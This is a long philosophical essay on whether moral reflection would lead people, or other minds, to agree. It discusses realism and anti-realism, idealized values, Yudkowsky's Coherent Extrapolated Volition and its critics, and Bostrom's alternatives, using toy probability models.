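Forethought concludes that people are more likely to share correct moral beliefs if realism is true, but that the truth would probably seem very weird, or even alien, to most of them. If what is good for the world is independent of everyone's attitudes, it might not resemble anything humans now care about, whereas it could not be entirely foreign to a person if it depended on her own attitudes. For example, the best experiences might be ones that no human could have, just as a bat could not understand what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. It might then be best to fill galaxies with minds whose lives we could not recognise as good.

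If the moral truth is alien, meaning that it contradicts most of people's intuitions, agreeing on it would be harder than Forethought suggests. People who reflect mainly by making their intuitions more consistent might find a fairly familiar truth, but they would probably miss an alien one. To accept an alien truth, they would need something that could overrule their intuitions.

Physicists accept quantum mechanics, even though it conflicts with almost everyone's intuitions about how objects behave, because experiments keep confirming its predictions. A moral proof from undeniable premises might likewise convince people of a counterintuitive moral truth, and so might an experience whose value nobody could doubt. Without something like these, the stranger the moral truth is, the less reason we have to expect people to agree on it. Even those who came to believe it might not want to act on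 it.

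## If morality rests on our attitudes, would improved attitudes coincide?

If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, nothing outside their minds draws them towards the same view. Agreement would have to come from the attitudes they start with or from the way they revise them.

Simple subjectivism, on which the good is whatever a person now prefers, leaves almost no room for accurate convergence, because many preferences are about the person who has them. A woman wants not to starve much more than she wants people in general not to starve, and as Forethought points out, a future society can't adopt everyone's special concern for themselves. But she doesn't need others to agree with her if she would be satisfied as long as her friends and family lived well and nothing dreadful happened elsewhere, because other people's values then make little difference to whether she gets what she wants.

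Simple subjectivism also makes it too hard to be wrong. Suppose a man spends his savings on keeping a robot dog comfortable because he believes it can suffer. If it feels nothing, he seems to have been mistaken about what was worth doing, even though he did what he preferred. Some philosophers have therefore tied value to the attitudes people would have in better conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an "ideal observer" would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. In 1989 David Lewis proposed that something is valuable if we would want to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible.

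Lewis's proposal is a dispositional theory, which treats being valuable as similar to being poisonous. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on how it would affect people who swallowed it, and the effect can differ from person to person. Peanuts, for example, nourish most people but kill a few. Lewis accepted that values would vary in a similar way if people's dispositions did. Michael Smith hoped that all fully rational beings would have the same dispositions, but he has since given up his argument for this.

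### Would two utilitarians want the same galaxy?

Forethought's argument against convergence under anti-realism starts from a case unusually favourable to convergence. Two people reflect and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. They agree on questions that have divided philosophers for centuries, but they still have to decide how to use a galaxy.

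Two utilitarians must first agree about what happiness is. Derek Parfit observed that quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. If one utilitarian thinks pleasure is a particular feeling and the other thinks it is any experience that a person wants to continue, they will count different experiences as pleasure.

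The two utilitarians must also agree about which physical systems have experiences, and which produce happiness most efficiently. One might favour trillions of small, simple minds and the other a few enormous ones. Even if both accept that any computer running the right program is conscious, they must still decide which experiences are best, and the candidates include some that nobody has ever had. If nothing in an experience itself settles how valuable it is, as Forethought thinks anti-realism implies, they could agree on every fact about an experience and still disagree about its value.

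Forethought thinks that the best experiences probably yield far more value for the same resources than almost all others. If two utilitarians differ even slightly about which experiences are best, one's ideal galaxy could therefore be worth little to the other. On this view, shared human preferences are unlikely to lead two people to the same choice from an "astronomical haystack" of possible experiences.

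One reply is that pleasant experiences attract people and unpleasant ones repel them, so both utilitarians could aim for whatever states minds find most attractive. Forethought answers that people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, and that some people seek out hard exercise or sad films while others avoid them. Someone can also crave an experience without thinking it valuable. What attracts people can therefore differ from what they value, but these examples would matter less to two people who both decided that only pleasure counts and that attraction is what makes an experience pleasant.

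Advisors could probably answer some of the questions in the argument. How many minds a given computer can run, for example, is a question of fact, and whether the computer is conscious at all may be one too. The two utilitarians therefore have fewer free parameters than they first seem to, though they could still disagree about which experience is best.

Non-utilitarians have more to settle. They need a theory of what makes a life go well, a view about whether anything else matters, such as beauty or wilderness, and a way to weigh these goods against one another. Suppose two people value both knowledge and happiness, but one gives knowledge twice the weight of happiness and the other gives it half. If each had a galaxy to design, one might build a civilisation of scientists and the other a civilisation of contented people who learn little.

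### How much would ten open questions matter?

Suppose, for illustration, that ethics has ten free parameters and that two people who reflect have an 80% chance of settling each one the same way. If the matches are independent, the chance that they agree on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The matches probably aren't independent, because people who agree about one moral question are more likely to agree about others. Suppose half of all pairs are like-minded and have a 95% chance of matching on each parameter, while the other half have a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the chance that a random pair matches on all ten rises to about 31%. If a single underlying difference settled every parameter, any two people would match on all of them or none, and the chance of matching on all ten would be 80%.

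But people may not need to agree on everything. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each mismatch halves the value one person sees in the other's ideal future.

| Relation between the ten matches | Chance of full agreement | Average value of the other person's ideal future |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 35% |
| Half of pairs like-minded, half not | 31% | 46% |
| All match or none do | 80% | 80% |

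How much value each mismatch loses matters as much as the number of mismatches. If the matches are independent, the average value kept is 82% when each mismatch loses 10% of the value, but 14% when each loses 90%. The argument from free parameters is therefore strong only if value is as fragile as *No Easy Eutopia* claims. Forethought would presumably also think an 80% chance of matching is far too high for a question with as many possible answers as which experience is best.

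### Would everyone reflect in the same way?

People also have to decide how to reflect. When two of a person's beliefs conflict, she must decide whether to tolerate the conflict or which belief to give up. She must also decide how much to trust her intuitions when a simple theory contradicts them, which arguments should persuade her, and how far she is willing to move from her present values.

If one procedure for improving our attitudes were objectively correct, everyone could follow it and might reach the same view. Forethought thinks an objectively correct procedure fits badly with subjectivism, because people usually become subjectivists out of suspicion of objective standards in ethics. A subjectivist could answer that some standards of reasoning, such as avoiding contradictions, apply to everyone even if moral standards don't. But a procedure that led everyone to the same view would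 need much more specific rules, which a subjectivist would struggle to justify to someone who preferred different ones.

Even people who follow the same procedure could end up with different views if they meet arguments and experiences in a different order. A standard model from probability theory shows how. An urn contains one red ball, which stands for trusting simple theories, and one blue ball, which stands for trusting intuitions. Each time someone faces a hard case, they draw a ball at random and decide the case by the approach it stands for. They then return the ball with another of the same colour, which makes similar decisions more likely in future.

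The share of red balls eventually settles, so she reaches a stable outlook, but the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two people who start with identical urns end up 33 percentage points apart on average, and more reflection doesn't bring them closer. If each urn had started with 50 balls of each colour, the share would almost always have settled between 40% and 60%. Chance differences in how people reflect can therefore separate them by an amount that depends on how firm and how similar their initial attitudes are.

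### Which ideal self should a person trust?

Forethought cites Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines this problem at length. Carlsmith contrasts humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the goal of making paperclips written into its code. Engineers could give Clippy more knowledge and check that its goal had stayed the same. Humans have no goal written down in this way, and their desires, habits and intuitions conflict. The idealizing procedure is supposed to turn these into coherent values. Nobody can check whether it has preserved a person's true values, because on this theory her true values are whatever the procedure produces.

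Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to build vast numbers of tiny mirrors that bounce light in intricate patterns, for reasons the original Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or turned into an alien.

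More ordinary changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist too, and that she would then be glad she had read it. If her ideal self must have full information, it has presumably read the novel. But she may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, and no further fact about the book would show whether she was right.

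She could try to choose an idealizing procedure on its merits, but the facts don't determine how much weight to give simplicity or intuition. She could use the procedure she now prefers, but she may be torn between several, or prefer one that would keep her ignorant. She could ask which procedure her ideal self would prefer, but even a brainwashed self might endorse the process that produced it. Her reasoning would also be circular, like a country trying to choose a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

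Carlsmith concludes that a person has many possible ideal selves and that none has final authority over her. She can treat them as advisors, but she has to choose which to trust, and that choice helps to create her values. Some choices can still be mistakes. If none of a man's plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats, torturing them would be a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith's criticism therefore counts much more strongly against the idea that each person has one precise set of ideal values than against conclusions on which nearly all of a person's ideal selves agree.

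If one person's ideal selves disagree with each other, it is harder to believe that nearly everyone's would agree. But if two people could each accept any of several ideal selves, they might be able to choose a pair that agreed. Their shared view would then be accurate by both their standards, although reflection alone would not have led them to it. An AI that tried to combine everyone's idealized wishes would need a rule for making such choices.

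Some people argue that anyone unsure whether different ways of reflecting lead to the same values should act as if they do. If they do, a person who sticks to her present convictions will miss out. If they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring to whatever procedure she picks. Some anti-realists reply that a woman who already cares deeply about wilderness does have something to lose, because a procedure she poorly understands might replace that commitment with one she has no more reason to hold. She has more reason to defer on questions where her values are still unformed, such as how many people there should be. Even there, the answer might never become obvious, and she might have to make difficult judgment calls however long she reflected.

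### Can consistent people want terrible things?

Making everyone's values consistent would produce agreement if there were only one fully consistent set of values. Sharon Street describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but don't contradict each other, and their possibility suggests that there is more than one such set. In an example from Parfit that Street discussed in 2009, a man cares about pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt.

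Another eccentric is an idealized version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun and has brought his other attitudes into line with that aim. If reasons depend on the attitudes that survive idealization, Caligula has a reason to torture. Street replies in part by separating moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. We can call the torture wrong, and do everything possible to stop it, while admitting that Caligula's own values give him no reason to stop.

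Many realists find this so hard to accept that they take it as an argument against subjectivism. It is less useful for predicting how real people would change. Most cruel people also care about somebody, so their attitudes conflict, and reflection might lead them to give up their cruelty. But they could also become consistent by giving up their sympathy. To predict which they would give up, we need to know which attitudes are stronger and which they want to keep.

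### What could hold people together?

For an anti-realist, the most natural reason to hope for agreement is shared human psychology. In the urn model, humans would all start with many of the same balls. Their shared hatred of agony might survive reflection even if neither logic nor moral facts required it. But shared psychology gives much less reason to expect agreement on questions humans have never had to answer, such as which of a million artificial forms of bliss is best. Aliens and AI systems might not share this psychology, so any agreement among humans might not extend to them.

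Some commenters on Forethought's essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's preferences to be satisfied. If everyone wanted this, their goals would partly coincide. Forethought replies that reflection may change people so much that this expectation resembles a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This objection is strong if people want to help those who are similar to themselves, but weaker if they have a general wish for people to live as they choose, which they could keep however different they became. But that wish would leave some questions open, such as how many new people to create, because people who don't yet exist have no preferences to satisfy.

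People might also come to agree by applying to ethics the standards of reasoning that have proved reliable in science and mathematics. For example, if simple theories tend to succeed in physics, people might agree to prefer simple moral theories. Carlsmith doubts that an anti-realist has a reason to do this. Scientists can justify a preference for simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple, but under anti-realism there is no independent moral truth for a simple theory to match. People might still agree because they happen to like simplicity, but their agreement would then depend on a shared taste.

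Constitutivists make the more ambitious claim that some values come with being an agent. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to choose, and must therefore value the same capacity in others. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula's values contradict commitments he has as an agent. Smith's recent argument that ideal agents would want to help one another and not interfere is also constitutivist.

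Street denies that merely being an agent commits anyone to particular values. David Enoch objects that a being could be content to be a "shmagent", which behaves much like an agent but lacks the aims that constitutivists consider essential. Constitutivists can reply that nobody deliberating about what to do has opted out of agency. Even if this reply succeeds, respect for other people's choices, like the two aims Smith gives his ideal agents, would settle few of the free parameters.

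### Could one side be wrong if neither has made an error?

In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis argues that even if perfect reasoners would still disagree about morality, it doesn't follow that moral truth is relative to each person or culture, as people often assume. He calls a disagreement "deep" if it would persist between people who had all the relevant information, reasoned without any malfunction, and knew this was true of both of them. He defends "divergentism", the view that moral beliefs can be true or false, that their truth is not relative, and that deep moral disagreement is possible.

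Davis illustrates the view with Judith Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson compared a woman who becomes pregnant despite using contraception to a homeowner who locks the window, only for a burglar to break through it. The homeowner doesn't have to let the burglar stay. Two people might know every relevant fact and objection, yet disagree about whether the comparison is good. According to Davis, one of them has made a "bare mistake". Nobody can point to faulty logic or missing evidence, so the only way to show who is mistaken is to keep arguing about the comparison.

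Davis thinks this can happen if moral truth depends partly on the rules people follow when they make moral claims, such as being consistent and judging without self-interest. Applying these rules takes judgment, and competent judges can differ. We could define a competent judge so narrowly that all competent judges agreed, but only by building particular moral beliefs into the definition. Davis compares morality, on this view, to a game whose rules don't allow a tie but never determine who won.

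It is hard to see what could make one player the winner of such a game. The philosopher Crispin Wright defended a similar view but abandoned it in response to the objection that a false belief must involve some fault in how the person formed it. Davis replies that bare mistakes, which involve no such fault, are an exception, because people can disagree about who has made one just as deeply as they disagree about abortion. This reply makes divergentism consistent, but it gives neither side a way to discover that it is wrong. In a society with superintelligent advisors, a divergentist and a relativist could predict the same lasting disagreements.

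A relativist can tell each side of a moral disagreement that it is right by its own standards, while a divergentist thinks both sides should go on claiming to be right and trying to persuade each other. Davis defends the divergentist view on practical grounds. A country either executes some criminals or executes none, so telling its citizens that there is no single truth about the death penalty doesn't help them decide.

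Davis also thinks reflection can give people "conviction" even when they can't agree. He defines conviction as the belief a person would still hold after considering every argument against it. A doctor deciding whether to switch off a patient's life support could ask a superintelligent advisor for the strongest objections to her view. If none changed her mind, she would have less reason to fear that an argument she had overlooked would make her regret the decision, even if a colleague who had heard the same objections still thought she was wrong.

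## Could an AI act on what humanity would want after reflection?

People who would never agree about everything might still agree about some things after reflection. An AI could try to predict those points of agreement and act on them without waiting centuries for people to reflect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He did not describe how to build one, and he warned that he might scrap the idea within a year.

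### What people ask for and what they want

Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to everything that might change people's minds. The AI would model people in enough detail to predict what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. It would also consider what kind of people they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, though he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He wants to become someone who hates nobody, and he would want this more as he matured. If he hated Steve less, his plan would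 horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured, since nobody forms values alone. It would count a desire only if the person who has it would want it to count.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates this proposal for AI from a theory about the meaning of "right", which says that asking what is right means asking what we would want after such a process. Someone can support the proposal but reject the theory. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a CEV would have no moral authority, and that implementing one was just his attempt "not to be a jerk". A moral realist, for example, could accept CEV as a decent way to make decisions while thinking that humanity's extrapolated wishes might be wrong.

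### When the AI acts and when it waits

Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in a person's volition "spread". Fred's volition has spread if he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and the AI cannot predict it more precisely. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if he wasn't.

"Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The distance is short for box B, because Fred would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. It is medium if a person would need a lot of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious, and long if he would find the wish incomprehensible.

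Wishes "cohere" when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, are fairly predictable and consistent, and face no strong disagreement. The AI acts only on wishes that cohere. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%.

Under these rules, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it treats very distant wishes mainly as warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

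Where people's wishes depend on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI keeps the options open. If their wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, it leaves the problem pending rather than guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

### Should the AI settle every galaxy?

Suppose an AI following these rules considers launching probes to settle every reachable galaxy, which nobody could reverse. It predicts that, after reflection, 70% of people would mildly favour this, for reasons that partly contradict one another, and 10% would firmly oppose it because they want most of the universe left wild. It cannot predict what the other 20% would want.

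Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining these wishes. As an illustration, we can score the strength and clarity of each group's wishes from 0 to 1, then multiply the group's share by both scores.

| Extrapolated view | Share of people | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 70 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +10.5 |
| Against | 10 | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Unpredictable | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | −10 to +10 |

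The total lies somewhere between −9.5 and +10.5, so the AI can't tell whether humanity is on balance for or against launching the probes. It therefore waits. It doesn't launch them, although seven in ten people favour doing so, and it doesn't make the galaxies a permanent wilderness, which would settle the question in the minority's favour. If a company tried to launch its own probes in the meantime, the AI might stop it, because preventing an action needs less agreement than taking one, and people on both sides might object to one company deciding for everyone.

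If the majority's wishes were strong and clear, scoring 0.9 on each, the total would be between about +37 and +57. Whether the AI would then go ahead depends on how much agreement it required, and Yudkowsky sets no threshold for that.

Waiting also has drawbacks. A million-year ban on settlement while the AI waits for an answer gives the minority most of what it wanted. Where people are already doing harm, caution could let it continue.

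The minority is also less secure than the example suggests. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules might make it too hard to correct the programmers' original design. He now saw CEV as only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people's extrapolated selves would want to replace it with. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite it completely. Such a majority could abolish the rule that let the 10% block settlement.

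Yudkowsky accepted that having an AI act on what humanity would want after reflection could end badly. If 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create minds and torture them, over the objections of the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the initial design, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world. He also expected that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. His main safeguard was an off switch that would let the programmers stop the AI but not steer the result.

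### Does CEV assume that everyone will agree?

Some critics think coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on a mistaken belief that reflection would end moral disagreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites Yudkowsky when criticising the view that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. It argues that societies function despite conflicts that no argument could remove, and that trying to align everyone may mean imposing one group's values on others.

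In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the belief that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They recommend working without the axiom, treating disagreement as permanent, and using norms and institutions to keep the peace.

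Leibo and colleagues argue that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This fits the evidence from philosophers, but no study has given people anything like the knowledge and time they would have under CEV. Leibo and colleagues also decline to assume convergence even on questions of fact, which is more than the case against moral convergence requires. They later distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those between incompatible values, and only the second kind is necessary for that case.

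On the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that CEV needs no such axiom, because people can have different values and CEV acts where those values happen to agree, without trying to create agreement. Yudkowsky's essay supports this reading. He wrote that the procedure "doesn't force anything", and that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later statement of his views, describes an AI that considers the views humans might settle on after reflection and acts on whatever has the most coherent support among them, which requires overlap but not unanimity.

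A co-author of the paper answered that people's values come partly from their society's norms, and that people can't easily tell which of their values other cultures share. Whoever builds a CEV would have to measure agreement using their own culture's assumptions, and the result could look like an imposed consensus to people elsewhere. For example, an AI that learned mostly from English-language books might predict that everyone would eventually reject arranged marriage, and classify its defenders as confused. This objection is stronger than the claim that CEV assumes universal agreement, because it applies even if CEV is defined without that assumption.

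Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that careful versions of CEV use uncertainty to restrain the AI. Their remaining objection is that CEV gives people's idealized wishes more authority than their present ones. It does, and anyone who doubts the authority of one person's idealized self has the same reason to doubt the authority of humanity's.

### Would more extrapolation bring people together?

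CEV can work only if people would agree about some things, though it does not assume they would agree about everything. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge and clearer thinking to remove some conflicts. He also argued that goodwill adds up across people, because those who love everyone want much the same thing wherever they live, whereas people who hate one another's nations have opposing wishes that cancel out.

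*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that coherence becomes harder the further the AI extrapolates, because people differ more in their abstract ideals than in their practical choices. CEV gives great weight to those ideals by asking what kind of people we wish to be. The paper favors combining humanity's wishes first and then extrapolating the result.

Combining people's wishes before extrapolating them would make agreement easier, but it would also build present mistakes into the starting point. In 1800, humanity's combined wishes would have included considerable support for slavery. It is also unclear how to extrapolate a compromise. An enslaver can learn what slavery is like for the enslaved and change his mind, but an average of his wishes and an abolitionist's doesn't belong to anyone who could learn this way.

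Yudkowsky would let the AI adjust how far it extrapolates until people's wishes cohere, and try one alternative order of steps if that failed. If both attempts failed, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything. He limited the search because a system that tried enough definitions could find one that produced agreement by chance. Even a limited search weakens the evidence. If people agree after 50 simulated years but not after 40 or 60, we learn little from that agreement about what they would want after reflection.

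Agreement about a few things could still be valuable. If people's wishes agreed only on preventing extinction and agony, the AI could prevent both and leave the galaxies alone. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he called CEV "emergency first aid" for civilisation. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that only a narrow range of futures is mostly-great, an AI that acts only on this agreement would prevent the worst outcomes without bringing about one of the best.

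### Could the AI do what is right instead?

An AI that did what is morally right would not need people to agree. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls the proposal to build such an AI "moral rightness". Its designers might not have to define "morally right", because a superintelligence that understood ordinary language could work out what they meant. The proposal assumes that some moral truths hold for everyone and that the AI could discover them. If the AI found no suitable truths, it could instead follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want after reflection, or shut itself down.

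Deciding when to give up the search would be difficult. An AI that searched until it was certain might never reach the fallback. Bob faced this problem when he asked his AI to pursue irreducible goodness.

CEV and moral rightness would lead to similar results if extrapolated people came to accept the moral truth. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since any moral argument that convinced everyone would affect what they wanted. The results would differ most if the moral truth was alien to humans, for example if the right thing to do was to turn all available matter into blissful minds. An AI that followed CEV would do this only if humanity's extrapolated wishes supported it, while an AI that followed moral rightness would do it regardless and might leave no room for humans.

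Bostrom also considers "moral permissibility", under which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated volition except where that would be morally wrong. Humans might then keep a galaxy for themselves, even if using it for blissful minds would be better. This assumes that moral truths exist and that they allow people to do less than the best. On the strictest form of consequentialism, only the best available act is permissible, so the AI would have to act as it would under moral rightness. If there were no moral truths, the exception would never apply and the AI would follow CEV, unless its designers had told it to shut down in that case.

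### Ideals without a single endpoint

Several recent papers still argue that AI should serve something better than people's present impulses, but don't predict that everyone's ideals will converge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values define no unique, unchanging target. It separates three problems: choosing a target, learning what people want and what an action would cause, and dealing with changes in the target over time. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) tries to solve all three with one prediction about humanity, so a mistake in the prediction would also give the AI the wrong goal. The paper instead treats an AI as aligned only relative to a specified target, which people could in principle test.

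Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose as a minimum standard that AI be competent at what it does while staying factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Beyond that, it should adapt to people's different values, for example on how to balance economic growth against conservation. Researchers can already partly check whether a model meets the minimum standard, by comparing forecasts with events or the model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities.

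Kazeev and Phan's floor differs most clearly from CEV when deception would help someone. If an AI following CEV predicted that people would on reflection approve of doctors lying to keep patients hopeful, it would lie. An AI following the floor would remain honest regardless of what people would want after reflection.

Kazeev and Phan defend the floor partly by arguing that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, competence, honesty and predictable rules. This is more convincing for accuracy than for honesty, since a swindler needs accurate beliefs but profits from lies. They also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. That is also a prediction about reflection, though a much safer one than a prediction of humanity's final values. The tradeoff is that the floor leaves most of the questions about the galaxies open.

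Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, and they allow for several good ways of life. Individuals and communities would choose what the AI helps them become. One person might want an assistant that just follows instructions, and another might want one that holds her to her long-term goals. This approach doesn't require predicting what everyone would agree on after reflection, but people with helpful assistants could still want to use the same galaxy in incompatible ways.

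### Whose wishes should count?

Yudkowsky would base the extrapolation on everyone alive and give the programmers no extra weight. He defends this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who fear they might be mistaken and are considering how to advise an atheist who is building a superintelligence. The atheist would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they would do better to tell him to look beyond his present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow that advice himself.

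The argument appeals to anyone who would rather share control than fight over it, but it gives a group less reason to include its rivals if that group expects to win. It also doesn't settle how to include everyone. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so if the AI extrapolated her present mind alone, the result might be nothing like the person her parents hope to raise. For a man with advanced Alzheimer's disease, the AI would have to choose between his present wishes and those he had before he became ill.

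Yudkowsky would leave such questions to the extrapolated population, which could change the membership rules for the next round. But the first round's members would make that decision, so the programmers' first list could affect every later one. He also disliked the idea of giving wiser people more votes, because whoever defined wisdom would in effect choose the winners.

He also did not want to begin by giving each person control over a separate share of the world. He argued that people who started with a collective procedure could later vote for independence, but people who started out independent would have no way to rewrite the rules together. A libertarian could fairly object that the vote for independence might never pass.

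### How could anyone check the answer?

An AI could also include the right people and still misjudge what they would want. Yudkowsky points out that someone could replace a person with a potted plant, read wishes from its waving leaves, and call the process extrapolation. Nobody would accept that, but a subtle mistake in a model of eight billion people would be much harder to spot.

To work out what someone would want if he "knew more", an AI has to choose what to teach his simulated self first, and no choice is obviously neutral. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could die out. The hunter-gatherer would have to learn a great deal before he could want to know this. If the AI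 taught him about farming or music instead, he might develop quite different wishes.

Predicting a population is easier in one respect than predicting a person. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree with some proposition, but can't predict what any one of them would think. Independent mistakes about individuals would largely cancel out across billions of people, but a bias in the AI would distort every prediction in the same way.

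More detailed simulations might reduce such errors, but a simulation of a person that is detailed enough might be conscious. Yudkowsky worried that avoiding conscious simulations could bias the predictions.

Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But a good outcome might horrify the judge. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky expected even the best future to shock people today in some way. A judge who rejected everything shocking would block moral progress, but one who had learned to overlook shock might approve a disaster, especially if the AI was good at arguing that it was not one.

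People could test the AI on predictions about shorter periods of reflection before they relied on it. It could make sealed forecasts of what thousands of volunteers would think about prisons or assisted dying after a year of study and discussion, and researchers could compare the forecasts with what the volunteers concluded. The researchers would need to keep the AI from talking to the volunteers, or it could make its forecasts come true by persuading them. Accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the AI can predict where a year of reflection leads, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a thousand years.

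## Would agreement take in all humans but no other minds?

Yudkowsky's extrapolation would start from every living human and leave out aliens and AI systems. This choice makes most sense if humans would largely agree with one another after reflection but other minds would not agree with them. Forethought says this view is common but thinks it is less likely to be true than it looks.

Forethought compares three possibilities, all assuming that no disaster or early irreversible decision interferes. With no convergence, beings with different preferences almost never come to share the correct view and act on it, even if they are all human. With human-only convergence, humans generally do, but aliens and AI systems don't. With broad convergence, a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems come to share the correct view and act on it.

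People can ask whether agreement would take in all humans but no other minds without first deciding whether moral realism is true. They only need to ask how similar two minds' values must be before reflection for the two to agree afterward. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extremes. Very similar values might end up far apart if reflection magnifies small differences. Or very different values might end up alike because they turn out to concern the same underlying thing, much as lightning and the spark from a doorknob turned out to be the same phenomenon.

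### Is human nature specific enough?

Forethought thinks shared human preferences are too vague to lead even two utilitarians to the same specific view of what is good. If all humans did reach the same view, something more precise must have guided them, such as unusually strong arguments or the felt value of certain experiences. But these would also guide other minds that could follow the arguments or have the experiences.

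Joe Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in *An even deeper atheism*. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth. One argument for this is that two goals can lead to the same decision in every familiar choice but to different outcomes under extreme optimisation. If a powerful agent searches a vast space for the option that scores highest on one goal, that option may score no better on the other goal than one picked at random.

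This argument doesn't depend on whether the minds are human. Carlsmith's example is the difference between classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering rather than increasing happiness. Both groups have the same kind of bodies and brains, and often read the same blogs. But if each took its view to the limit, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track through the middle of the network, so it hardly matters which train a passenger takes until the lines split and run to opposite ends of the map.

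Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce a much better future than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that humans are hopelessly far apart. But he objects that convergence among humans is a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. He adds that if the differences between humans turned out to be harmless, that might be evidence about how dangerous the differences between humans and AI systems are.

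A toy model shows that a narrow target does not by itself favour broad convergence over human-only convergence. Suppose reflection multiplies every difference in values by the same unknown factor, which could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, with each power of ten equally likely. Two humans start one unit apart, and a human and an alien start much further apart.

| Starting distance between human and alien | Final distance that counts as agreement | No convergence | Human-only | Broad |
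|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1 unit | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 units | 1 unit | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 100 units | 0.001 units | 65% | 10% | 25% |

In this model, human-only convergence is unlikely unless humans are vastly closer to one another than to aliens. But narrowing the target a thousandfold, as in the last row, makes broad convergence less likely without changing the likelihood of human-only convergence. Forethought's argument therefore depends on its further claim that arguments or experiences could guide minds to a narrow target when human psychology could not.

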